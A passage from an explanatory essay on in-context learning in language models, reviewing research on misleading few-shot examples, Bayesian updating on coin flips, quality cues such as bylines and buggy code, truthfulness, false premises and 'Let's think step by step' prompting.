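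This pattern is called overthinking because the model seems to have the right answer midway and then replaces it with a wrong one. The term is fair if the goal is a true label. But in a document that has called sport "business" 40 times, the next sports story will probably get the same label, and a sensible reader asked to continue the document would copy the error too. The attention heads show that the model can repeat the error by matching and copying, without representing anything like a careless or dishonest author.

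### Four ways examples go wrong

Even correct examples can mislead a model. Early users of GPT-3 noticed four problems in particular, which often overlap.

The content of an example can leak into the answer, a problem called contamination. With the "French:" and "English:" labels, adding one solved example lowered GPT-3's translation score from 33.3 to 27.6. Reynolds and McDonell looked at the outputs and found that the model had treated the example as an earlier part of the same story. This is a reasonable reading, since consecutive sentences usually belong together. With ten examples the score recovered, presumably because ten unrelated sentences don't look like a story.

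A model overfits when it picks up a pattern that the examples share only by accident. One user gave GPT-3 some real Google results as examples and asked it to invent new ones. GPT-3 put a Wikipedia page at the top even for search terms that were unlikely to have one. A description without examples gave more realistic results. A person who had seen only those few searches might have made the same mistake. More varied examples usually help.

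Examples can distract a model from a description that would have worked better alone. In informal tests, a GPT-3-type base model sorted about 60% of ten-item lists correctly without examples and about 25% with 32 examples, but the newer Mixtral 8x7B showed no clear difference. Assistants can have similar trouble. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026), the 2-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma-4 scored 52.7 without examples and no more than 46.1 in any of the five conditions with examples. The next larger version scored up to 12 points higher with examples than without. These drops are hard to explain as a sensible reading of the document, because seeing 32 sorted lists wouldn't make a person forget how to sort one.

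Finally, the presence of examples suggests that the text is a study guide or a test. Suppose someone wants a striking first sentence for a novel and labels three good ones "Example 1", "Example 2" and "Example 3". Teachers choose sentences under such headings to illustrate a point, so they tend to be plain and typical, and the model's fourth sentence may be duller than the first three. Presenting the same sentences as entries in a novelist's notebook would make a better fourth sentence more likely.

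## Whether models update on examples as Bayes' rule requires

The strong form of the claim that a prompt is evidence is that a model's probabilities match those Bayes' rule gives for some set of possible sources. The weak form is that clues move the output in the right direction, though perhaps by the wrong amount. Researchers have mostly tested which form holds with coin flips and similar data, for which they can calculate the correct probabilities.

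### Predicting a coin

Suppose a coin has a fixed but unknown chance of landing heads, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first. Bayes' rule then gives the chance of heads on the next flip as

(heads so far + 1) ÷ (flips so far + 2)

After seven heads and three tails, this is 8/12, or about 0.667.

The probability of a sequence here depends only on how many heads and tails it contains. Heads-heads-tails has a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and tails-heads-heads has 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12. Statisticians call flips exchangeable if every reordering of them is equally probable. Bruno de Finetti proved that a predictor treats flips as exchangeable exactly when it predicts like a Bayesian reasoner who believes the coin has a fixed but unknown bias.

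Exchangeability implies the martingale property, meaning that if the predictor fills in missing flips itself, its prediction should stay the same on average. Suppose we invent the eleventh flip, choosing heads with probability 0.667. The prediction for the twelfth flip rises to 9/13, or 0.692, if the invented flip is heads, and falls to 8/13, or 0.615, if it is tails. The weighted average is still 0.667 because an invented flip contains no information about the coin.

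Suppose a model predicts heads with probability 0.72 after generating heads and 0.64 after generating tails. The average, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is 0.693, so the model now tends to favor heads more strongly than before, although it has received no new data. Over many flips, such shifts add up to a drift that is inconsistent with Bayesian inference about a fixed coin, whatever the model's prior.

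### Drift in long continuations

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, ran this test with coin flips on Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some cases, GPT-4. The prompt said that the flips were independent and came from the same coin, then listed 20, 50 or 100 of them as ones and zeros. Each model continued the list 200 times. The researchers checked whether the later part of the continuations differed from the earlier part by more than an exact Bayesian predictor's would.

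With 50 flips in the prompt, most models passed when they generated 25 more; GPT-4 was the main exception. Failures were more common when they generated 100 more. In a longer test with 100 flips in the prompt and 1,000 generated, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B drifted steadily towards 1.

A second experiment used numbers from a bell curve with an unknown mean and a known variance of 1. When the true mean was −1, every model except GPT-3.5 failed even on short continuations. GPT-3.5's numbers had a variance of only 0.71, but a Bayesian predictor's variance has to be above 1 because its uncertainty about the mean adds to the known variance. The third experiment used invented patient records, each with a fever entry and a diagnosis, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 deviated from the Bayesian predictions.

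Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. That is right if "Bayesian" means exact agreement with Bayes' rule, but any approximation will fail that test over a long enough run. If a model had a 1% chance of a lapse at each flip, the chance of at least one lapse would be 22% over 25 flips and 63% over 100. The researchers make the same point without these numbers, and so rely mainly on short continuations. The failures with bell-curve numbers are therefore stronger evidence against Bayesian updating than the drift over 1,000 flips.

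All of these models date from 2023 or earlier. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only two with instruction tuning, generally did worst, while Mistral-7B and the largest GPT-3 came closest to Bayesian behavior on the coin task. The results therefore count somewhat less against base models than the overall conclusion suggests.

One could also object that a list of flips in a real document may not come from a fixed coin. Someone may have invented the flips, and people who do this tend to alternate too often. A reader who allowed for this would take the order of the flips into account, and could fail the martingale test while reasoning perfectly about the document. But this objection could excuse almost any result, since any distribution over texts is a mixture of some set of sources. It also gives no particular reason to expect a drift towards 1.

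### How large the errors are

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) replied in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*. They accept that a model sensitive to order can't be exactly Bayesian about exchangeable data, and ask how much the errors increase log loss. After 256 coin flips, Qwen2.5-7B's log loss was 0.020 bits per flip higher than the Bayesian predictor's, and the 14-billion-parameter version's was 0.011 bits higher. These differences are small, since the log loss for predicting a fair coin is at least 1 bit per flip on average. The researchers calculated these scores after mixing 1% of uniform guessing into the models' probabilities, which limits the penalty for extreme predictions.

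The extra loss was higher on a harder task, continuing a list of number pairs that lie near a straight line. For the 7B model, it was 0.39 bits after 25 examples and 0.13 bits after 100.

Chlon and colleagues also prove that the extra loss from using a single order of examples equals the extra loss that remains after averaging the predictions over many orders, plus the loss added by not averaging, which is never negative. Shuffling the examples across several runs and averaging the predictions therefore does not increase the loss on average, and may reduce it.

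These small losses are compatible with the drift that Falck and colleagues found. Chlon and colleagues scored each prediction on data they supplied, whereas in the martingale test a model continues from its own output, so its errors can accumulate. Also, after 256 flips, reporting the share of heads so far is almost as good as applying Bayes' rule. The two methods differ more when there are few examples, because the share gives zero probability to any outcome that hasn't occurred yet. With few examples, the models' predictions were clearly closer to Bayes' rule than to the share.

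Base models do less well when the evidence is a statement. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) tested base and instruction-tuned versions of models such as Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral 7B. Given an opening such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", all of them gave heads a higher probability than tails. Adding a sentence that stated the percentage of heads had little effect on the base models, which still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%.

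A list of example flips worked better than a statement of the coin's bias. Three flips already improved the predictions of Llama-3.1-8B a good deal, although even 100 did not fully correct them. A careful reader who believed a statement that the coin lands on heads 20% of the time would give it far more weight than three flips.

*BayesBench*, from mid-2026, shows that models can also get the size of an update wrong. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) gave seven instruction-tuned models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, a series of 100 flips, one per turn of a conversation. The models' predictions usually moved in the right direction, but those of smaller models often moved too little, and those of larger models often moved too far towards 0 or 1.

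In another task, a model read 50 film ratings by one viewer, judged which of four types the viewer belonged to, and predicted the viewer's rating of a further film. Larger models were better at identifying the type, but better identification did not reliably come with better rating predictions. In terms of the mixture formula, a model can have a better posterior and still fail to use it in the continuation. The models were bound to fall somewhat short of the Bayesian predictor, because it had each type's full range of ratings and they had only averages.

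### Why later examples count for less

Under Bayes' rule, the log odds grow in proportion to the number of examples if the examples are independent and equally informative. The log odds seem to grow more slowly in language models.

Gupta and colleagues tested models on a coin whose chance of heads dropped from 75% to 25% after 50 flips. The best fit to the models' predictions came from multiplying the earlier counts of heads and tails by a factor slightly below 1 before adding each new flip. If the factor were 0.9, a flip from ten places back would count about a third as much as the latest one, and all past flips together would never count for more than ten. The model therefore couldn't become very certain, however long the list got. Discounting old flips this way is sensible only if the coin's bias might change.

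Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) use a formula to describe a similar discount in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They showed models up to 128 examples, answered as a persona such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist would answer them, and then asked whether a given statement was something the model would say.

They also steered the models. Steering means adding a vector to the activations, the numbers that a network computes at one of its layers. To get the vector, they subtracted the average activations for one set of texts from those for a contrasting set. Their formula combines both influences:

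log [p ÷ (1 − p)] = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

Here p is the probability of the persona's answer, N is the number of examples, m is the strength of the steering, and the constant b represents the prior log odds. The researchers fit a, b, γ and α to the data.

If α were 0, every example would add the same amount of evidence, γ, as Bayes' rule requires for independent examples. With α between 0 and 1, each example adds less than the one before. At α = 0.5, the evidence grows with the square root of N, so 100 examples add as much as 10 would at α = 0. The following table gives p for the invented values b = −4 and γ = 1.

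| Examples | No discount (α = 0) | Discount (α = 0.5) | Discount, with steering (a·m = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 9 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 36 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

The probability plotted against N^(1−α) follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly at first, fastest around one half, and then levels off. Steering adds the same amount to the log odds however many examples there are, as changing the prior would. In the table, steering lowers the number of examples needed to reach a probability of one half from 16 to 9.

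Bigelow and colleagues fit the formula to some steering strengths and predicted the results for others. With Llama-3.1-8B, the predictions correlated at 0.98 with the measured probabilities, averaged over five persona datasets. Results were similar for Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama. All were instruction-tuned versions, so the experiments provide little direct evidence about base models. The formula describes averages over many prompts better than individual answers, and it fails under very strong steering, when the answers approach chance.

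The discount does not follow from Bayes' rule. The researchers added it because earlier studies had found that models' predictions improve as a power of the number of examples. Examples from the same source partly repeat each other, which can justify some discount but doesn't explain why it should follow a power law. The finding that the effects of examples and steering add up in log odds is more informative, because they could have interacted in many other ways.

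### What a good fit can prove

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a formula for how fast an ideal Bayesian learner should improve with more examples and compared it with three non-Bayesian formulas. For small models trained on GINC, the artificial language from Xie and colleagues, they fit each formula to the first 5% of every learning curve and predicted the rest. The Bayesian formula had an average error of 4.9%, and the others had errors between 6.2% and 11.4%. The priors recovered by the Bayesian formula were roughly equal, as they were in the training data.

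On seven instruction-tuned models trained on real text, all four formulas had average errors of 16% to 17%, and most differences between them were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues therefore don't claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners. Their formula makes the log odds grow in proportion to the number of examples, while Bigelow and colleagues' formula makes them grow more slowly. Since both formulas describe real models fairly well, a formula's good fit to a rising curve is weak evidence for the theory behind the formula.

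Whether a model counts as Bayesian can also depend on the prior one assumes. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained small transformers to predict, among other things, the colors of balls drawn from urns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the training data came from only two urns, one with 20% red balls and one with 80%, and that a new sequence has seven red balls in ten draws. Two predictors can both follow Bayes' rule and still give different probabilities that the next ball is red. A predictor that considers only the two training urns gives 0.80, because under that assumption the draws almost certainly came from the second urn. A predictor that allows for any mix of colors gives 0.67.

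The trained networks behaved like one of these predictors or like a weighted average of them. Training on more urns made them allow for any mix. With an intermediate number of urns, they allowed for any mix at first but relied on the training urns after longer training. Some researchers had called the more general behavior non-Bayesian because it was not optimal for the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that one should ask under what assumptions it is Bayesian.

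A model trained on the web may be updating correctly from a different prior when its predictions differ from a reference. The martingale test largely avoids this problem because no prior over the bias of a fixed coin is consistent with drift.

### Copying circuits and gradient descent

Other accounts of in-context learning describe what the network computes. One centers on induction heads, which copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, as in the Ann and Sam example. According to another, the network's layers carry out something like gradient descent, the method used in training. They adjust an internal solution step by step to reduce its error on the examples, while the network's parameters stay fixed.

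These accounts and the Bayesian one can both be true. Bayes' rule specifies a prediction, and the network may compute it by copying or gradient descent. For example, when points lie near a straight line, the Bayesian estimate under a bell-curve prior equals a least-squares fit with a penalty on large coefficients, which gradient descent can compute. Wurgaft and colleagues likewise distinguish the strategy a model follows from how the network implements it, and they treat induction heads as a matter of implementation.

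Copying and Bayesian inference compete as explanations when they predict different outputs. After the sequence heads, tails, heads, tails, heads, tails, someone certain that the coin has a fixed bias gives heads a probability of one half. An induction head favors heads, because heads came after tails both times. But a Bayesian reader who suspected that someone had made up the sequence would also favor heads, so this case can't show whether a model is copying or making an inference about the document.

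Effects that no sensible reader would show, such as the best order of examples varying from model to model, are more useful for telling the explanations apart. Chlon and colleagues trace order sensitivity to the positional encoding, the signal that gives the network each token's place in the text. Their account attributes a departure from Bayes' rule to how the network is built rather than to what the order might imply about a document.

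### Which claims about prompting need exact updating

Most practical advice about prompts holds even if a model updates on evidence by more or less than Bayes' rule requires. Adding the label "Answer:", for example, will usually still help, as will adding examples when a task is unusual.

To predict how many examples will overcome a prior, one also has to know how strongly the model discounts the examples. Their order may affect the result, and the model's probabilities may not reliably measure its uncertainty.

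The limit on how often the pretender in the croissant example can reveal itself assumes that the model samples from the exact mixture. The drift in long lists of coin flips suggests that this assumption becomes less reliable as the model's own output makes up more of the text.

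## Quality cues, expert names and the standard of the continuation

Prompts also contain quality cues, which indicate how good the surrounding text is, and a base model tends to continue at that standard. Gwern Branwen remarked in 2020 that if a prompt sounds like the work of an uncreative person, GPT-3 will predict more uncreative text. For the same reason, Branwen warned against typos in *GPT-3*, because the model may infer from them that the author is an idiot.

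### Why training rewards matching

A base model's loss depends on how well it predicts the text that actually came next, whether that text was good or bad. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of functions that follow clean code contain a bug, compared with 40% of those that follow buggy code. After buggy code, a model that gives the next function a 99% chance of being correct averages a loss of 2.67 bits on whether the function is correct, while a model that gives it a 60% chance averages 0.97 bits. Training therefore favors the 60% forecast, even in a network that could write every function correctly, and the best predictor has to model careless programmers' mistakes as well as correct code.

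A low temperature can raise the standard somewhat. Careless programmers make many different mistakes, so the correct version may be more probable than any particular bug, even when most functions have a bug.

The model's own errors can lower the standard of its continuation. A model continuing an expert's text will sometimes make an error that no expert would make, because its ability is limited. Once in the text, the error makes a careless author more probable. Sampling from the exact mixture of sources would leave each source's share unchanged on average, so this kind of decline comes from the gap between the model and the authors it imitates. Some early users of GPT-3 found that long stories got worse if they let the model run on, so they generated several continuations every few sentences and kept the best one.

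### Openings and bylines

Sabeti ran an informal test of quality cues in *GPT-3*. The prompts had the same invented title and author but four different first lines, and Sabeti published the first five stories that GPT-3 generated for each. One line described the text as "an award winning short story", and another read "I wrote this short story plz enjoy". An award-winning story described a crowd that gathered to see a ship "like pilgrims at an altar". One of the "plz enjoy" stories opened with the claim that it was true and had happened to the narrator's family in 1999. The first line that Sabeti expected to do worst also produced stories with more spelling and grammar errors.

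The results matched Sabeti's prediction, but Sabeti knew which opening each story came from, and there were only five stories per opening. The first lines changed both the kind of story and its quality. People who post their own stories online may simply prefer a chatty narrator.

An author's name is another quality cue. Branwen found that the line "A new essay by Gwern Branwen (gwern.net):" was enough to make GPT-3 write a convincing imitation of Branwen's essays. With a name in the prompt, the model imitates the author's subjects, opinions and verbal habits as well as the quality of the writing, so a name works best for someone who wants all of these.

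In the Expert Generator, Reynolds and McDonell's story about a machine that summons experts, the model supplies the expert's name. GPT-3 named Carl Sagan to explain why the sky is blue. It named von Neumann for the small algebra problem, but the character only stared. For the question of how to ensure that advanced AI is aligned, it named Elon Musk, and the character replied that humankind must merge with AI.

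The choices suggest that GPT-3 was generating names that would fit such a story, which favors fame over qualifications. Even a well-chosen name can't give the model an ability it lacks.

### Bugs after buggy code

Code is good for testing quality matching because a program can check whether the output works. OpenAI's *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports such a test on Codex, a GPT model further trained on public GitHub code. The researchers wrote a subtly wrong solution to each of 30 programming problems, with errors such as counting one step too few. Each prompt contained three solved problems, with either correct or subtly wrong solutions, followed by a new problem. There were 158 problems in total.

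Codex wrote worse code after buggy solutions in the prompt than after correct ones, and the gap was wider for larger models. A comment telling it to write correct code even if the previous code had bugs helped only a little. Codex also did worse with no solved problems in the prompt than with three correct ones, which fits the view of prompts as evidence, since much of the code on GitHub is mediocre.

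OpenAI thought it unlikely to matter much that the buggy examples might have confused the model by being unlike its training data, because GitHub has plenty of code with similar errors. The effect of model size supports this view. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) points out that larger models still wrote more correct code than smaller ones after buggy examples, but the gap between their results after buggy and clean examples was wider. Larger models are better both at programming and at detecting the standard of the surrounding code.

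The largest drop in the literature is weaker evidence of quality matching than its size suggests. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) gave four models the beginning of a function to complete. When the beginning contained a potential bug, the share of functions that worked fell from 41.1–54.9% to 0.5–3.1%. The bug was in the function being completed, so the model had to notice it and work around it to produce working code. In many failures, the model wrote the same ending as it would have for a correct beginning. These failures aren't quality matching, which would require the model to react to the bug.

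More recent experiments have found similar effects in coding assistants. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Comment Traps*, tested GitHub Copilot and Cursor with 1,000 defective Python files. They moved the defective lines into a nearby comment, which a computer ignores when it runs the program, and had the assistants fill the gap. The commented-out lines led to more defective code, up to 58.17%. Explicitly telling the assistants to ignore those lines reduced the defects by at most 21.84%.

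Labeling the commented-out lines "Vulnerable" made little difference, although a human programmer might well think that someone had disabled them because they were wrong. This looks more like copying than a judgment about the author, though the copying may reflect a pattern in real files. Huang and colleagues compared commented-out code with similar working code in the same files and found that the commented-out version was one to eight lines above the working one in about 63% of cases. A model that has learned this pattern will predict that the next lines resemble the comment.

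### Matching a standard or copying a pattern

In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) studied how far bad code spreads through coding agents, which are post-trained models that explore a project and edit its files. In one experiment, the agents had to fill in a missing piece of a real C or C++ project at the site of a known security flaw. Similar code elsewhere in the project was either secure or insecure. Across five models, the share of secure solutions averaged 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from 91% to 42%.

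When the researchers asked three of the agents to review their own flawed code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. When asked why they had written the code that way, they cited similar flawed code elsewhere in the project 76.5% of the time. A reminder to follow good security practice raised GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% in secure projects, but only to 68% in insecure ones.

In another experiment, the agents wrote a new web application in a folder next to finished ones. Insecure finished applications lowered the share of new ones that were correct and secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points, and secure ones raised it by 4.4 points. Finished applications with kinds of flaws that did not apply to the new one had only small and inconsistent effects.

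This last result counts against the idea that the agents infer a careless author and then write carelessly. Someone who stores passwords unprotected probably makes other security mistakes too, so if the idea were right, any flaw should make every other kind somewhat more likely. Instead, the agents mostly repeated the particular flaws they were shown. A weak general effect could still exist, since even the relevant flaws changed the results by only a few points. The agents' training also rewards working code, which may suppress imitation of a careless author more than it suppresses following a project's conventions. The same experiment with base models would be more informative.

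### Truthful answers and truthful authors

Popular misconceptions are another test, because a base model can have learned the correct answer and still assign the misconception a higher probability. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, for example, the largest GPT-3 answered that you would have seven years of bad luck, while the smallest answered, "You smash a mirror." The largest models were generally the least truthful, as one would expect if they had learned human misconceptions better. The comparison somewhat exaggerates this trend because, while writing the test, the researchers dropped questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly.

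TruthfulQA also tested the largest GPT-3 with prompts that encouraged it to be more or less truthful. With the helpful prompt, 58% of its answers were truthful, compared with 94% for a human. But an answer such as "No comment" counts as truthful, and only 21% of GPT-3's answers were both true and informative. Changing the prompt had a large effect on the share of truthful answers but not on the share that were both true and informative. The helpful prompt apparently made the speaker more cautious but no better informed, which is still evidence that a prompt can change what kind of speaker the model imitates.

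*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposes an explanation for how a model might do this. Some writers in the training data are more truthful than others, and the truthful ones tend to share other features, such as a formal style or a habit of citing sources. A model could group these writers into a truthful persona and use it to answer questions on subjects it has never seen them write about. As evidence, the researchers found that a model's internal activations indicated whether its answer would be truthful before it started writing. They also found that training a model on true answers about some topics made it more truthful about others.

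The evidence view predicts these findings if truthfulness is a trait of the inferred author. They would also fit a model that represents truth directly, without representing authors. The researchers' experiments with artificial data help distinguish these explanations, because truthfulness carried over to new cases only when the truthful authors in the training data had something in common.

### Claimed and displayed quality

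A prompt can claim that its text is good or show it directly, and the two may have opposite effects. In an example with invented numbers, experts write 5% of the pages on some subject and are right 90% of the time, while other authors are right 50% of the time. Real experts rarely introduce themselves as world-renowned, so the phrase "By a world-renowned expert" appears on 1% of their pages and 10% of everyone else's. Precise notation appears on 60% of the experts' pages and 2% of the others.

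| Cue in the prompt | Likelihood ratio for an expert | Chance of an expert | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5% | 52% |
| "By a world-renowned expert" | 0.01 ÷ 0.10 = 0.1 | 0.5% | 50% |
| Precise notation | 0.60 ÷ 0.02 = 30 | 61% | 74% |
| Both, if independent | 0.1 × 30 = 3 | 14% | 55% |

For the claim, the calculation is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 for experts and 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095 for others, so the probability that the writer is an expert is 0.0005 ÷ 0.0955, or about 0.5%. For the notation, it is 0.03 ÷ 0.049, or about 61%. Adding the claim to a page with good notation removes most of the notation's benefit.

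Whether a claim of quality helps depends on where it appears in the training data. "Award winning" may have helped Sabeti because it often appears above stories that won awards. Quality shown in the writing itself is more reliable because it is harder to fake. Few people who can write "expert" can also use precise notation correctly.

Someone who wants text better than they can write themselves can borrow the opening. For example, the prompt can contain a summary and a passage by Kurt Vonnegut, then the words "another passage by Kurt Vonnegut" and a summary of the story they want. If experts are right 90% of the time, even making the model certain that an expert is the author can't raise its accuracy above 90%. Asking for work beyond any human author brings further problems.

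### Cues built into training

Nobody knows how often a cue appears in good and bad web documents, so researchers can conclude little when it fails to improve the continuation. They can avoid this problem by adding the cues to the training data themselves.

Nitish Keskar and colleagues at Salesforce did this in 2019 with CTRL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters. Every training text began with a control code that named its source, such as Wikipedia, books or a particular internet forum. Reviews also had a code for their star rating. After training, the model continued the same opening words as a different kind of text depending on the code in front of them. The researchers also ranked the likely sources of a passage by measuring how probable it was after each code and applying Bayes' rule, treating all the codes as equally likely beforehand.

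OpenAI's *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* suggests the same method as a solution to buggy code. It proposes labeling training code by quality and giving the model the "high quality" label whenever people use it.

Tomasz Korbak and colleagues tested a closely related idea in 2023. They trained small models from scratch on text in which an automatic scorer had marked each segment as good or bad with a special token. In separate experiments, "bad" meant offensive language, personal information such as email addresses, or badly formatted Python code. When a prompt started with the token for good text, the models produced up to ten times less of the unwanted content than ordinary models did, even though they had also learned from the bad text. This worked better than training a model normally and correcting it afterwards.

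In 2025, Tianyu Gao and colleagues at Princeton used web addresses, which most web documents already have, as a cue. Their method, MeCo, places the site's address above each document for the first 90% of training and omits it for the last 10%, so that the finished model also works without one. A model with 1.6 billion parameters matched the benchmark performance of standard training with a third less data. Starting a prompt with Wikipedia's address made harmful text less likely, and a made-up address, factquizmaster.com, improved answers to common-knowledge questions.

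The made-up address can't have worked by making the model recall documents from that site, so the model must have inferred from the words in the name what kind of page would be there. Training was also faster when the researchers replaced the addresses with meaningless codes, so marking which documents came from the same place was enough to speed it up.

These are the clearest tests of the mechanism because the experimenters know what each cue means. A control code always appears with its own source and never with the others, so its likelihood ratio is enormous, and the researchers can change the code while keeping the rest of the prompt the same. Korbak's tokens also had no meaning before training, so the model could not have been obeying a request. But the experiments show only that a model uses a reliable cue when it has one. They don't measure how reliable phrases such as "award winning"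 are on the web, or how much those phrases influence an ordinary base model.

### Expert roles in assistants

Telling an assistant that it is an expert, as many prompting guides recommend, has mostly made little difference in tests with factual questions. In a study that first appeared in 2023, Mingqian Zheng and colleagues tested 162 roles on 2,410 factual questions, using models from four families. Overall, adding a role did not improve accuracy. Choosing the best role for each question in hindsight would have improved it considerably, but the researchers' methods for predicting the best role often did no better than choosing at random.

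Researchers at the Wharton School reached a similar conclusion in December 2025 after testing six models on difficult multiple-choice questions in subjects such as science and law. Telling a model that it was an expert in the relevant field generally had no significant effect, except with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Telling it that it was a layperson, a young child or a toddler often lowered its accuracy. Earlier that year, the same group reported that threatening a model or offering it a tip had no general effect on its scores either.

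These results apply only partly to base models. Post-training has already rewarded an assistant for correct answers, so its answers are close to its best before the prompt mentions an expert. In the invented example above, this is like starting with a 99% chance of an expert instead of 5%. A favorable cue can then improve the answers almost not at all, while a strong unfavorable one can still make them worse, which is the asymmetry the Wharton group found. The instruction view also explains this asymmetry, since a model that follows a request to play a toddler should make mistakes.

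For a base model, the words "You are a world-class physicist" are evidence about the kind of document they appear in, which in recent training data is often a prompt for an assistant. The exam questions in these tests also signal quality, because a hard, well-written physics problem already suggests a page by someone who knows physics. Testing expert cues in base models would require varying the byline on otherwise identical documents and, ideally, counting how often such bylines appear above good and bad text in the training data.

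### False statements in the prompt

*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Kümpel and colleagues, July 2026) compares base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 to test whether the way a claim is expressed affects how readily a model goes along with it. The researchers took 3,462 facts, replaced each with a falsehood such as "London is the capital of France", and expressed each falsehood in 19 ways. The model then answered two yes-or-no questions, one about the true statement and one about the false one. It counted as following the prompt only if it rejected the truth and accepted the falsehood. The researchers left out facts that a model got wrong without the false statement.

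Most base models followed the false statement at least as often as their instruction-tuned versions. The main exception was Qwen3-8B, whose instruction-tuned version followed it 18.1% more. In the Llama and Gemma families, larger models followed it less often than smaller ones.

The general pattern fits the evidence view. If a document contains the claim that London is the capital of France, the text that follows will probably be consistent with it, whether the document is a story, a logic exercise or wrong. An assistant's training rewards true answers, which can lead it to contradict the document. Du and colleagues suggest instead that instruction tuning makes models attend more to the prompt, but that seems to predict the opposite result.

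Averaged across models, appeals to authority and a formal tone were among the most persuasive ways to state a falsehood, and hedging with words such as "might" was among the least. A reader judging the source would show the same preferences. So claimed authority seems to have some influence, at least over whether a model accepts a particular statement.

But commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" and a tone suited to small children were also among the most persuasive, and neither is a sign of expertise. They may work because of what usually follows them. When an adult tells a child a fact and then asks about it, the child is expected to repeat it. Suppositions were persuasive as well, but they may not have misled the model, since after "Suppose London is the capital of France", "London" is the correct answer within the exercise.

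## Why "Let's think step by step" and similar openings work

"Let's think step by step," the best-known prompt for reasoning, is worded like a request, but for a base model it is the opening sentence of a worked solution. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) put a question after the label "Q:" and then wrote "A: Let's think step by step." The model continued from there. Because the phrase follows "A:", the answer has already begun, and its first sentence indicates that the working will come before the result.

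Reynolds and McDonell used a similar opening in 2021, "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." As Kojima and colleagues note, the phrase encouraged multi-step reasoning on a simple arithmetic problem, but Reynolds and McDonell did not measure its effect on a range of tasks.

### The first words of a solution

Kojima and colleagues prompted each model in two stages. In the first, the model wrote its working after "Let's think step by step". In the second, a program added "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" to the whole text and took the first number the model wrote next. The comparison prompt ended with "A: The answer (arabic numerals) is", which leaves hardly any room for working. The experiment therefore compares an opening that leads into working with one that skips it.

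MultiArith and GSM8K are collections of school word problems that take several steps to solve. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Test | Straight to the answer | "Let's think step by step." |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | MultiArith | 17.7 | 78.7 |
| text-davinci-002 | GSM8K | 10.4 | 40.7 |
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | MultiArith | 25.5 | 66.1 |
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | GSM8K | 12.5 | 43.0 |
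| Original GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | MultiArith | 3.3 | 19.0 |

The famous figures, in the first two rows, come from a model that OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions, so that training may explain part of the gain. It can't explain the gains of the two base models, PaLM and the original GPT-3. Eight worked examples raised GPT-3's score to 44.3%, much more than the phrase did. Smaller versions of GPT-3 scored below 3% with or without the phrase.

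Kojima and colleagues also tried 15 other phrases in the same position, using text-davinci-002 on MultiArith. Here are some of the results:

| Opening of the answer | Type | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step." | instructive | 78.7 |
| "First," | instructive | 77.3 |
| "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." | instructive | 72.2 |
| "Let's think" | instructive | 57.5 |
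| "The answer is after the proof." | instructive | 45.7 |
| "Don't think. Just feel." | misleading | 18.8 |
| "Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer." | misleading | 18.7 |
| "By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby." | irrelevant | 17.5 |
| "Abrakadabra!" | irrelevant | 15.5 |

"First," worked almost as well as "Let's think step by step". Many worked solutions begin with it, though it is not an instruction. The model could write out its working just as freely after the irrelevant phrases, but its scores stayed near the 17.7% it got without any phrase.

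The low score for the phrase that announces an incorrect answer fits both the instruction view and the evidence view. A model following instructions would make a mistake on purpose, and a document that begins with this phrase probably contains a mistake. The result for "First," is harder to explain as following instructions, though it comes from one instruction-tuned model on one test.

### Selecting a worked solution and computing with it

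"Let's think step by step" can help because it makes a worked solution a more likely continuation than a bare answer, and the written steps then make the final answer more likely to be correct.

The second reason is that a transformer runs every token through the same number of layers. If the next token has to be the final answer, the model must do the whole calculation in a single pass. If it first writes "13 − 4 = 9", it can read the 9 from the text in later passes and only has to do the next step.

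Each step may also be more familiar than the whole problem. Ben Prystawski, Michael Li and Noah Goodman proposed in 2023 that steps help because training documents are local, meaning that each covers only a few closely related things. Suppose some documents describe the altitude and climate of towns, others describe climate and crops, and none mention altitude and crops together. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that 90% of high towns are cool, that half of all towns are cool, and that potatoes grow in 80% of cool towns and 10% of warm ones.

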